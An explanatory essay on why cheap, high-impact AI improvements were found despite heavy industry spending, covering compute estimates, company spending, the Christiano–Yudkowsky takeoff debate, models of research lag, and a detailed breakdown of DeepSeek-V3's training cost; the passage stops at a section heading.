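# Cheap, high-impact ideas in AI found despite heavy industry spending

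## How language models are built and what the industry spends on them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Since 2020, the companies that build them have raised their spending from millions of dollars to many billions. Several of the large improvements in this period cost little but came late, even though the companies could presumably have paid for any obvious improvement. Researchers found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. They also found that a model answers hard questions better if it first writes out its reasoning, that a much shorter procedure can train a model on human preferences, and that plain reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) works on problems whose answers a program can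 check. These cases may mean that companies are missing easy gains, or only that discoveries take time. To judge which is right, it helps to know how developers build a model and where the money goes.

### From raw text to a product

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built Chinchilla, a research model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens of text (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022).

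Building a language model starts with text, much of it from the web. Engineers filter the text and cut it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes one fairly small collection. It contained web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, but only if the link had earned a minimum score from other users, a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. The collection had 20.3 million documents and 16.2 billion words. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, had a vocabulary of 50,257 entries and produced 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. At the same rate, Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens correspond to roughly a trillion words.

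Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Most are arranged in large grids, and the program multiplies its numerical representation of the text by one grid after another to get a probability for each entry in the vocabulary. The parameters start at random values, so the first predictions are useless.

The training loss measures how bad the predictions are. For each position in the text, the program looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next, and records −ln p. The loss is the average of these values:

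L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | the tokens before it), summed over T tokens.

A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, and one that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. No model reaches zero loss on real text, because several words can reasonably follow the same sentence. Hoffmann and colleagues include a constant in their formula for the loss to represent the lowest achievable loss.

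Pretraining is the long stage of training that lowers the model's loss. The program runs a batch of text through the model, computes the loss, and works backward to find how a small change in each parameter would alter it. It then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch. In their standard setup, Kaplan and colleagues made 250,000 of these updates, each using 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about half a million tokens. They found that the loss falls along smooth curves as models, data and computation grow, a pattern researchers call a scaling law.

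Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, or with four more questions in the style of an exam paper. Even so, it often has the ability to answer correctly. Chinchilla, a base model, averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on academic and professional subjects.

Everything after that is post-training. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which repeats the next-token procedure on a much smaller set of well-written answers. They may then ask people which of two answers is better and train the model toward the preferred kind. For mathematics or programming, they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

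Inference means running the finished model. The model takes in a user's question as tokens and produces one new token, the program appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. AI companies offer this as a product, either through a website or as a service that other companies' software can use.

### Counting the computation

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that a computer chip performs on decimal numbers. Compute, in the jargon of the field, is the quantity of such calculation that a run uses. A short rule estimates it:

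C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains the factor of six in an appendix. In the forward pass through the model, each token requires two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass requires about four more, for a total of six, because the program has to compute how the loss depends on both the parameters and the intermediate results, and each of these takes about as much work as the forward pass.

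For the model of 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

This computation would take almost nineteen years on a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second, or about a week on a thousand such machines working together with no loss of efficiency.

The rule is approximate, partly because it leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues dropped this term because it was small for the models they studied. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimate 5.76 × 10²³. An error of that size rarely matters when comparing runs that differ by factors of ten or a hundred. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each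 token, so for these models N counts only the active parameters.

Under this rule, a developer with a fixed budget can double the parameters and halve the tokens, or do the reverse, without changing the compute. The formula does not show which split gives the better model.

The same reasoning gives the compute needed for later stages. Inference needs only the forward pass, so each token takes about 2N operations, or 140 billion for a model with 70 billion parameters. Serving that model would take as much compute as pretraining it once it had processed 4.2 trillion tokens for users, three times the number in its training data. A popular product can reach that total, so a smaller model that performs as well as a larger one keeps saving money for as long as people use it.

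Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than pretraining, but it can use far fewer tokens. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to write the answers, another through a reference model for comparison, and then the usual training computation, for a total of about 10N operations per token. Suppose a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model on a million problems, with sixteen answers to each and a thousand tokens in each answer. That is 16 billion tokens and about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, or about 2% of the compute for pretraining. Longer answers or more rounds raise the figure in proportion, and it can go much higher. Still, somebody who already has a base model can test an idea about post-training with a small fraction of the compute used to pretrain it.

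### Where the money goes

A company's bill for compute covers three different activities, and public arguments about what a model "cost" often mix them up.

The final training run produces the model the company releases. The rule C ≈ 6ND covers only the pretraining part of this run.

Before the final training run, developers train many small models to choose settings and test ideas, and a good number of these trials produce nothing useful. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to decide how large to make Chinchilla and how much data to train it on. In one series of these experiments, each model used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so even the largest run took about half a percent of Chinchilla's estimated compute. The researchers explain that so much preparation is needed because a developer can typically train a model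 of the largest size only once.

Serving users is the third activity, and it grows with the number of customers.

Few companies have published how their spending divides. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave a partial view when it filed the prospectus for its initial public offering on October 26, 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access took at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. This figure combines final training runs with experiments, so it doesn't show what any single model cost.

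### How far spending has risen

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. That comes to about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule. If a chip of the time sustained 30 trillion operations per second and rented for $1.50 an hour, the final run would have cost roughly $4 million to $5 million.

Company accounts are available for later years. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) report Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which is their spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and the chips inside them.

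| Period | Spending | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Final training run of GPT-3 | $4–5 million, on the assumptions above |
| 2024 | Capital spending of the four technology companies | about $250 billion, worked out from a percentage in Fitzgerald |
| 2025 | Anthropic, compute and infrastructure | $7.33 billion (Reuters) |
| July–September 2026 | Anthropic, compute and infrastructure | $9.9 billion (The Tribune) |
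| 2026, full year | Capital spending of the four technology companies | $720–740 billion, as the companies forecast in October (Fitzgerald) |

The rows measure different things, so adding them up would be misleading. Anthropic rents much of its capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so some of the same chips appear in both its accounts and theirs. The four large companies also build data centers for purposes other than language models. The order of magnitude is still clear enough. In three months of 2026, one developer spent about two thousand times the estimated cost of the GPT-3 training run, and more than it spent in all of 2025.

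The companies expect to spend more. In an amended filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of that in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends through 2045.

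When companies spend this much, a better method quickly saves more than it cost to develop. The research group Epoch AI, on its page *AI software progress*, describes such improvements as ways for models to reach the same capabilities with less computation. A method that cut Anthropic's $5.93 billion bill by a tenth would have saved nearly $600 million in half a year. Every frontier laboratory, meaning a company that trains models at or near the largest scale of its time, has had a similar reason to look for savings and has employed people to find them. Why, then, were there still cheap improvements to find?

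## The argument that heavy spending leaves few cheap gains

The best-known argument that few such improvements should remain comes from a dispute over how suddenly AI will transform the world. The dispute is between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected a gradual change, because people generally learn to build a slightly worse version of a thing before they can build the thing itself. He made a testable forecast that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. When the two men debated online in late 2021, much of the debate was about whether a small group with a new idea can leap past an industry that is already spending heavily.

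### Christiano's argument

Christiano starts from the premise that large rewards draw many searchers, who will try different routes to any improvement that would obviously be valuable. Nobody has to know in advance which route will succeed. People only need to see what success would be worth, which is easy for a company with a compute bill of several billion dollars. In Alexander's (2022) version of the argument, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, if a trivial change would make an AI company's product ten times better, the company will make the change. He compares a company that missed such a change to a manufacturer that designs excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive finally notices, sales jump from almost nothing to millions of units. A jump like that can happen only if somebody has ignored an obvious source of profit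 for years.

The next premise is that researchers take the cheap gains first. They have limited time and computing power, so they tend to start with the experiments they expect to yield the most for the resources used. They sometimes guess wrong, so the premise holds only on average.

Christiano concludes from these premises that most of the remaining gains in a crowded field are small or costly. Progress then consists of many modest steps by many groups, and the total rises smoothly. He said in the debate that a single project may still leap ahead when its engineers learn a trick they had been missing, but that the leading projects already know such tricks.

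He meant this as a statement of what usually happens, and he gave rough numbers. He would be surprised if research produced something worth vastly more than was spent on it, but not by a tenfold return in a case picked out because it worked. He found it implausible that more than 30% of progress comes from unexpected methods that jump over the competition. He also allowed considerable room for being wrong about AI as a whole, and according to Alexander, he put the chance of a fast transformation at about one in three. One cheap discovery therefore can't refute him, but a run of them making up a large share of all progress would count heavily against him.

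The argument is also stronger in more crowded fields, and in November 2021 Christiano did not think language modeling was very crowded. He judged it three or four orders of magnitude smaller than the semiconductor industry. Hoffmann and colleagues published their correction to the balance of model size and data only months later. By Christiano's standard, then, a cheap discovery in 2022 is a mild surprise, but an equally cheap and equally large one in 2025 or 2026, after spending had grown, would be a serious problem for his view.

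### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's answer is essentially that nobody can price an important insight until somebody finds it. Investors and research managers back what has already worked. They can see that a better method would be worth billions, but not which of many odd-looking projects contains it, so large rewards can make people search hard in the wrong place.

He also doubts that a weaker version always comes first. A method may need several ingredients and do almost nothing until the last one is in place, so no partial success alerts competitors. Alexander reports one of his examples, the digital currency Bitcoin. A year before it appeared, nobody had built a currency with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers likewise built the first airplane that flew at all, rather than enlarging one that almost flew.

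Christiano replied that new methods usually start out worse than the old ones and improve for some time before overtaking them. In a small field nobody pays attention during that period, but in a large one people notice and invest well before the new method is better, as they did with early automobiles. Another participant in the discussion drew the opposite conclusion from the same history, arguing that a new method gets little money while it is worse, which leaves more room for a sudden improvement once money arrives.

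The two men tested their views on a real case, a program called EfficientZero that learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play. The best-known earlier program of this kind, DeepMind's MuZero, learns an internal model of the game and plans with it, but it trains that model only on a few numbers, such as the predicted reward. EfficientZero also trains the model to predict its own encoding of the next screen, which has hundreds of numbers or more and gives a much richer signal at each step. One outside estimate was that MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to reach the same level. Beth Barnes, an AI researcher who took part in the conversation, thought the change was so obvious that she could not understand why DeepMind had not tried it. She recalled that people had been discussing it since around 2018.

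Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a rich laboratory had missed a large gain in a field it cared about. Christiano answered that few people worked on learning Atari games from so little play, that the skill had almost no commercial value, and that a small academic group held the previous record. If DeepMind had really tried for that record and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10% to 20% chance of making big progress.

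His explanation is reasonable, and it limits what the case can show about products with billions in revenue. But the case shows that a cheap idea experts call obvious can go undeveloped for about three years when little money depends on it. Yudkowsky expected the decisive advance in AI to come from a neglected area like this, while Christiano expected researchers to move into any such area before that happened.

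### The boundaries of a field

One reader of the debate objected that Christiano's prediction depends on how broadly he defines a "field". When the Wright brothers began, few people worked on heavier-than-air flight, but many worked on flight in general, including balloons and airships. Startups regularly beat large firms in software, a crowded field, but a defender of Christiano can always say that the startup was alone in working on its particular problem. If defenders can narrow the field this way after every surprise, none of them can count as evidence against his prediction.

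It is especially hard to judge how crowded a field is in language model research. In 2021 many people were building language models, but far fewer were studying how to word a request so that the model reasons better. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering, came from either a crowded field or a nearly empty one, depending on how broadly the field is defined.

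Other readers suggested ways to repair the theory. Progress in a narrow field comes in jumps, which average out across many fields. One should also count the failures. If startups as a group earn 10% a year while the rest of the economy earns 5%, the famous successes may just be the lucky outcomes of a risky business. If startups as a group earn 100%, investors are missing something. For AI, this means defining the field before looking at the discoveries. A sensible definition would include any work that lowers a developer's costs or improves its product, because a frontier laboratory has a reason to pay for all of it. Under that definition, neither chain-of-thought prompting nor a better balance of model size and training data can be dismissed as a niche.

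Another objection is that smooth progress may attract many searchers, rather than result from them as Christiano reasons. Where there are plenty of small, profitable improvements to make, a company can employ thousands of competent people to make them. If so, crowded fields would progress smoothly even if the crowd had not removed any large gains, and adding people to a field with a few big discoveries to make would not make its progress smoother.

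How easy an improvement is to find also depends on who is searching. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham (2026) treats an improvement as low-hanging fruit only relative to a particular searcher. His searchers include AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task through many steps on their own. On a loose reading of the evidence up to March 2026, he estimates that agents could advance the state of the art on optimization problems by about a month of professional effort before they stop making progress. They gain most where only humans have worked before. When other agents have already worked on the same program, the next agent adds much less, so two agents are not equivalent to two humans. Similarly, a thousand researchers with the same training and habits may explore fewer ideas than their number suggests, and a newcomer may easily find something they all missed.

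### Searching costs money

Even a well-run search misses some gains. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz proved a version of this for financial markets in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected everything anyone could learn about a company, an investor who paid for research would earn no more than one who simply looked at the price, so nobody would pay for research. But without research, prices could not reflect what it would have revealed. A market in which information costs money therefore cannot be perfectly efficient. Its prices settle at levels that are wrong by just enough for investors to earn back what they spend on research.

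Research laboratories are in a similar position. Suppose that testing an idea costs $100,000 in salaries and compute, and that one idea in fifty works. Each success then costs $5 million, including the 49 failures. If a typical success is worth $5 million, the laboratory only breaks even and has no reason to search harder. But someone who looks only at a success will see a $100,000 experiment that returned fifty times its cost, and will wonder why nobody ran it earlier.

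This explains some apparent bargains, but only up to a certain size. A one-tenth cut would have saved Anthropic nearly $600 million, enough to pay for almost 6,000 tests at $100,000 each. So a cheap gain of that size should remain only if the chance of finding it was very small, if the laboratory expected to keep little of the benefit (for instance, because rivals would copy the method), or if somebody made a mistake.

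### Fast exhaustion and new paradigms

Yudkowsky and Christiano both connect smooth research with a gradual transformation, and jumps with a sudden one. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, treats the smoothness of research and the speed of the transformation as separate questions. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he describes two schools of thought. The first, which he loosely associates with Christiano, is that people who try to do something in machine learning soon get close to the best that their data and hardware allow. The second is that a very large number of improvements remain, which take thousands of person-years to find and together make the method orders of magnitude more efficient.

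Byrnes leans toward the view that people reach the limit quickly, and thinks the history of language models modestly supports it. By his rough count, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to perhaps a factor of ten, excluding the adoption of the Transformer (the network design behind today's models) and the correction by Hoffmann and colleagues. He still expects a sudden transformation. He argues that if improvements within one approach run out fast, a wholly new approach, or paradigm, will also go quickly from its first crude version to nearly its full strength. The world would then have no long period of gradual refinement in which to adjust. He expects the next paradigm to need little compute and no large body of training text, so researchers could test changes to it much faster than changes to language models.

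He acknowledges that this is weak evidence and that he has never trained a language model. His count also covers only the efficiency of training. He puts learning from human preferences and training models to reason in a separate category, as important changes that nobody can properly express as efficiency. Several of the cheap discoveries since 2020 belong in that category. Even if ideas for more efficient training run out quickly, that is little evidence about how long ideas in the other category go undiscovered.

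His distinction is still useful because it allows for bursts of progress. A new kind of model makes new improvements possible, people find the easy ones within a few years, and then progress slows until the next change. As long as the field keeps changing, cheap discoveries could keep appearing for decades even if nobody had neglected anything.

### Four dates for one idea

It therefore matters how long an idea has been available. Every idea has four dates that are easy to confuse.

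| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The idea would work with the models and hardware that now exist |
| Found | Somebody first uses it successfully |
| Published | Outsiders can read about it |
| Widely used | Most developers who could benefit have adopted it |

The discovery lag is the time from the feasibility date to the first successful use by anyone. An unexploited gain is an improvement that well-funded developers have not found or used, even though it is worth far more than it would cost to find. An idea can have a short discovery lag and still become an unexploited gain if somebody publishes it and the large companies ignore it.

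Suppose an idea becomes feasible in January 2021. A laboratory finds it in June 2022 but keeps it secret, a university group publishes it in January 2023, and most developers use it by January 2024. The discovery lag is 17 months, but it would appear to be 24 months if measured to publication, or 36 if measured to the point when most developers use the idea. Secrecy makes the lag look longer, so the publication date gives only an upper limit.

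The feasibility date is harder to determine because it depends on experiments nobody ran. An idea that someone could have written down in 2018 may look old even if no model at the time was good enough to benefit from it. An idea might also have worked earlier without helping enough to justify the effort. Byrnes suggests that the correction by Hoffmann and colleagues made little difference until training runs became very large, and that revealing the old error took a series of expensive runs. If he is right, the lag was shorter than it appears from the dates. Setting the feasibility date too early makes an idea seem neglected when it was not.

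### A stock of unfound ideas

Even with perfect knowledge of all these dates, the mere existence of unfound gains would not show that anyone had been careless. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, makes this clear. In a system that is roughly stable over time,

L = λ × W,

where λ is the average number of arrivals per year, W the average time each one waits, and L the average number waiting at any moment. It holds for customers in a shop and equally for ideas that nobody has found yet.

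Suppose, for illustration, that 4 valuable ideas become feasible each year and that each goes undiscovered for 1.5 years. Over ten years, 40 ideas would go undiscovered for a combined 60 years, an average of 6 undiscovered ideas at any time. A critic who says that half a dozen valuable improvements remain undiscovered and a defender of the laboratories who says that people find each one within about a year and a half could therefore both be right.

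More searching does not always reduce the number of cheap ideas waiting to be found. Suppose 4 such ideas become feasible each year and take an average of 18 months to find, so that an average of 6 are waiting at any time. If laboratories double their efforts and the average wait falls to 9 months, the number waiting drops to 3. But if better models also double the number of ideas that become feasible, to 8 a year, it returns to 6. A steady stream of cheap discoveries also doesn't show whether research is excellent or terrible. In a stable system, people find ideas at the same average rate as the ideas become feasible, whether each one waits a month or a decade.

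### Telling the explanations apart

The argument is about whether 1.5 years, or whatever the true figure is, counts as negligence. Four kinds of evidence bear on it.

| Evidence | If developers leave gains unexploited | If discovery only takes its normal time |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the lag | Years, although the models, hardware and motive were all in place | Short after the true feasibility date, longer where tests were expensive |
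| Independent finders | Usually one, with nobody else close | Often several, within months of each other |
| Size of the gain | Large gains wait as long as small ones | Large gains go quickly, and old leftovers are small |
| Trend as spending grows | Lags stay long | Lags shorten |

Frequent independent discoveries of the same idea suggest that the lag before discovery is short. Suppose that many groups search independently and that their combined chance of finding an idea is the same every month. If the average lag is 1.5 years and the first group takes half a year to publish, the chance that a second group finds the idea in that half year is 1 − e^(−0.5/1.5), or about 28%. With an average lag of 6 years, it is about 8%. This reasoning doesn't apply to teams that react to the same new model or rumor, because their discoveries are not independent.

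Whether a cheap gain counts against this argument depends on both its size and how long it was feasible before someone found it. Finding a large, cheap gain three months after it becomes feasible is what we should expect of a busy field, but a five-year delay is hard to excuse unless the gain was small for most of that time and grew with the size of training runs.

The positions differ most on the trend over time. On Christiano's view, lags should shorten and large cheap gains should become rarer as spending rises a thousandfold. Yudkowsky's view gives no reason to expect this, because more money does not help researchers know where to look. On Byrnes's account, quick discoveries should come in a burst after each change of paradigm, then decline until the next one.

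Recent lags between an idea becoming feasible and someone finding it will look short even if nothing has improved, because nobody can record the lag of an idea that has not yet been found. Of the ideas that became feasible in early 2025, those in the record by late 2026 all have lags of less than two years, and the slower ones are missing. A fair comparison has to give every group of ideas the same number of years to be found. For example, it could compare the share of ideas feasible in 2020 that people had found by 2022 with the share of those feasible in 2024 that they had found by 2026. Even then, the total leaves out ideas that nobody has found, so any such share is an overestimate.

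## What counts as cheap: the case of DeepSeek-V3

Judging whether developers neglected an idea also requires knowing how much it would have cost to find, and published costs are easy to misread. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that came close to the leading American models on many tests, and reported that training it cost $5.576 million. Press reports compared that sum with the billions American companies were investing. The figure is probably right, but it covers only the last stage of the work.

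### Four meanings of cost

"Cheap" can refer to at least four different sums.

| Cost | What it includes | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | Computer time for the run that produced the released model | What would it cost to repeat the work, knowing exactly what to do? |
| Reported experiments | Computer time for the trials whose results the developers published | What would it cost to check the published evidence? |
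| Full search | Every trial, including failures and abandoned directions | What did the discovery cost the people who made it? |
| Inherited resources | Earlier models, methods and hardware that the project relied on | Who was in a position to make the discovery? |

Arguments about neglected gains depend mostly on the cost of the full search, because a laboratory also has to pay for the experiments that fail. When a small group beats a large one, the resources it inherited matter too. For example, a university team may be able to afford every experiment for a new post-training method but be unable to test the method until a company releases a base model.

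All four sums usually leave out salaries. For a project that needs little computer time, salaries can be the largest cost.

### Rebuilding the published figure

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, made the H800 to comply with US export rules. The chip has the same computing power as Nvidia's H100 but slower connections to other chips, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour, and assumed a rental price of $2:

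2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

Epoch AI worked through the pretraining figures in January 2025. Training on each trillion tokens took the cluster 3.7 days, or about 180,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took 2.66 million GPU-hours over 55 days. The remaining 124,000 or so GPU-hours went to later stages of training.

DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the cost figure covers only the official training of V3, and excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation is a trial that removes or changes one component to see how much it contributes. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes this passage and blames the general public's reaction for the confusion.

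Some readers suspected that DeepSeek had understated even the final run. The rule C ≈ 6ND offers a check. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so N is 37 billion:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI rounds this to 3 × 10²⁴. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper by DeepSeek's own engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), puts the training computation at about 250 billion operations per token, which comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ for the whole run. Most of the difference is probably computation that grows with the length of the text, which the simple rule leaves out.

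Epoch AI assumes that each chip could perform at most 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, the cluster could have done about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in the reported time, so the run used about 23% of the hardware's theoretical capacity. The reported time would be impossible only if that figure were near or above 100%. Epoch AI thought 23% was so unimpressive that it was harder to explain why the run had cost so much than why it had cost so little.

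The check is limited because outsiders have to trust DeepSeek's figures for the number of tokens and hours. Anyone can count V3's parameters, since DeepSeek released them. Nothing in the published figures suggests that the token or hour count is wrong.

### Where the saving came from

Willison's *DeepSeek v3* compared the model at its release with Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Meta had trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens using 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as DeepSeek used. V3 nevertheless scored about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best American models of 2024.

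Most of the difference comes from a design called a mixture of experts. Llama 3.1 is a dense model, in which every token passes through every parameter. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, each token instead passes through only nine of 257 small networks, called experts. One expert in each of these layers processes every token. A scoring step called the router rates the other 256 for each token and picks the eight with the highest scores. The layer then combines the experts' results.

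The arithmetic shows how much this saves. Each of the 256 experts has three grids of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers, so the experts in all 58 layers hold

58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion parameters.

Each token uses eight of every 256 experts, which amounts to about 20 billion parameters. Adding the 17 billion parameters that all tokens share gives the 37 billion above. The model can store what 671 billion parameters can learn, but each token requires only about a twentieth of the computation that using all of them would take. Zhao and colleagues compare V3's 250 billion operations per token with 394 billion for a dense model of 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B.

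A mixture of experts works badly if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, because the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Earlier designs added a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, which spread the work but also interfered with learning to predict text. DeepSeek adjusts the router more directly by adding a small correction to each expert's score, raising it when the expert gets too few tokens and lowering it when the expert gets too many.

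DeepSeek spread the experts over many chips, which also creates a communication problem. Each token's data, a list of 7,168 numbers, has to travel to as many as eight places in each of 58 layers. Epoch AI calculated that just sending this data to the experts would move about 10²⁰ bytes over the whole run. On the slower of the cluster's two kinds of connection, that would take more than eleven days. The results also have to come back, and the backward pass repeats both transfers, so communication could easily have taken longer than the 55 days of the actual run.

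DeepSeek reduced the time chips spent waiting for data in two ways. It overlapped communication with calculation, so the chips worked on one batch of tokens while data for another was on its way. It also routed each token to experts that tended to be close together, where data could travel over connections about four times faster.

The third saving comes from using shorter numbers. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers, while V3 does most of its large multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which can represent only 256 different values. These take half the memory, and the chip can multiply about twice as many per second. Their rounding errors are larger, so DeepSeek kept the more sensitive steps at higher precision. Patel and colleagues note that leading American laboratories had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time.

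According to published figures, training Llama 3.1 405B took about ten times as many operations as training V3, and DeepSeek's chips completed about a sixth more operations per hour than Meta's. Nearly all of the elevenfold difference in chip-hours therefore comes from doing less arithmetic. Shorter numbers and overlapped communication contributed more than that one-sixth gain, though, because without them the traffic between experts would have used up much of the saving.

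DeepSeek's best-known invention, multi-head latent attention, did little to bring the training cost down to $5.576 million. It saves memory when people use the model. To produce a new token, a language model uses information from the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. Attention needs two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which is used to calculate how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries the token's information. The model does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. Recalculating every key and value for each new token would be wasteful, so the program stores them in the key-value cache. In a long conversation the cache becomes very large, and the chip spends most of its time reading it.

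One earlier remedy lets several heads share the same keys and values, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that models built this way perform worse. With DeepSeek's method, the model learns during training to compress the keys and values of all heads into one shorter list, and it stores only that list. According to Zhao and colleagues, V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, while Llama 3.1 405B, whose heads share keys and values, needs 516. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs about 7 gigabytes and Llama about 52.

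But the chip has to do more arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that attention takes as much calculation as the rest of V3 once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek's tests on its previous model suggested that the compressed version gives better answers than the sharing methods, although Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust those results.

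### What came before the final run

DeepSeek had developed several of these methods before it began training V3. Its previous model, DeepSeek-V2, appeared in May 2024 with the compressed attention memory and the same style of experts. V2 was also a large project. Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needed 155 billion operations per token, over 60% of V3's figure. Patel and colleagues say that the attention method alone took a team several months, plus computer time for trials. DeepSeek published the results of many ablations but not the total hours they used, so nobody outside the company can work out the cost of even the reported experiments.

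Other companies' spending gives an idea of what the full search cost. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three developers. Two, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D computing spending when they went public in January 2026. For each released model, Denain and Wu converted an estimate of the training computation into dollars, using ranges for rental prices and for how efficiently the chips ran. The figures for OpenAI came from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

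| Company | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. The shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and it drops to about 12% without the company's video models. Chips also tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so shares of computation would differ from these shares of spending. But even at the highest of the three shares, more than three quarters of the money went to other work.

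Denain and Wu expected companies trailing the leaders to spend a larger share on final training runs, because they can learn from others which ideas work. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, the search behind its $5.576 million final run would have used between $25 million and $58 million of computing. This is a rough estimate, since DeepSeek may have searched more or less efficiently than the others, but it is a better estimate than $5.576 million of what it cost to find out how to build V3.

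The total is much higher if it includes the resources DeepSeek inherited. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading and had invested in 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before any American export restrictions. High-Flyer set up DeepSeek as a separate company in May 2023. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, and that it had spent about $1.6 billion in total on servers and $944 million on operating them. These are outside estimates, and Patel and colleagues were confident only that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

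Only part of this cost belongs to V3, because High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips, used them for trading, research and serving customers, and still had them when V3 was finished. The final training run used about 4% of the estimated 50,000 chips for two months. But the large stock of chips let DeepSeek's researchers try many ideas without waiting for computer time, an advantage a newcomer with $6 million would not have had. Patel and colleagues also suspect that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. If so, V3 benefited from OpenAI's spending too.

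Only V3's final training run was cheap. The model's design came out of more than a year's work at a well-equipped company with about 150 employees, so V3 is a poor example of a large gain that anyone could have achieved for a few million dollars.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

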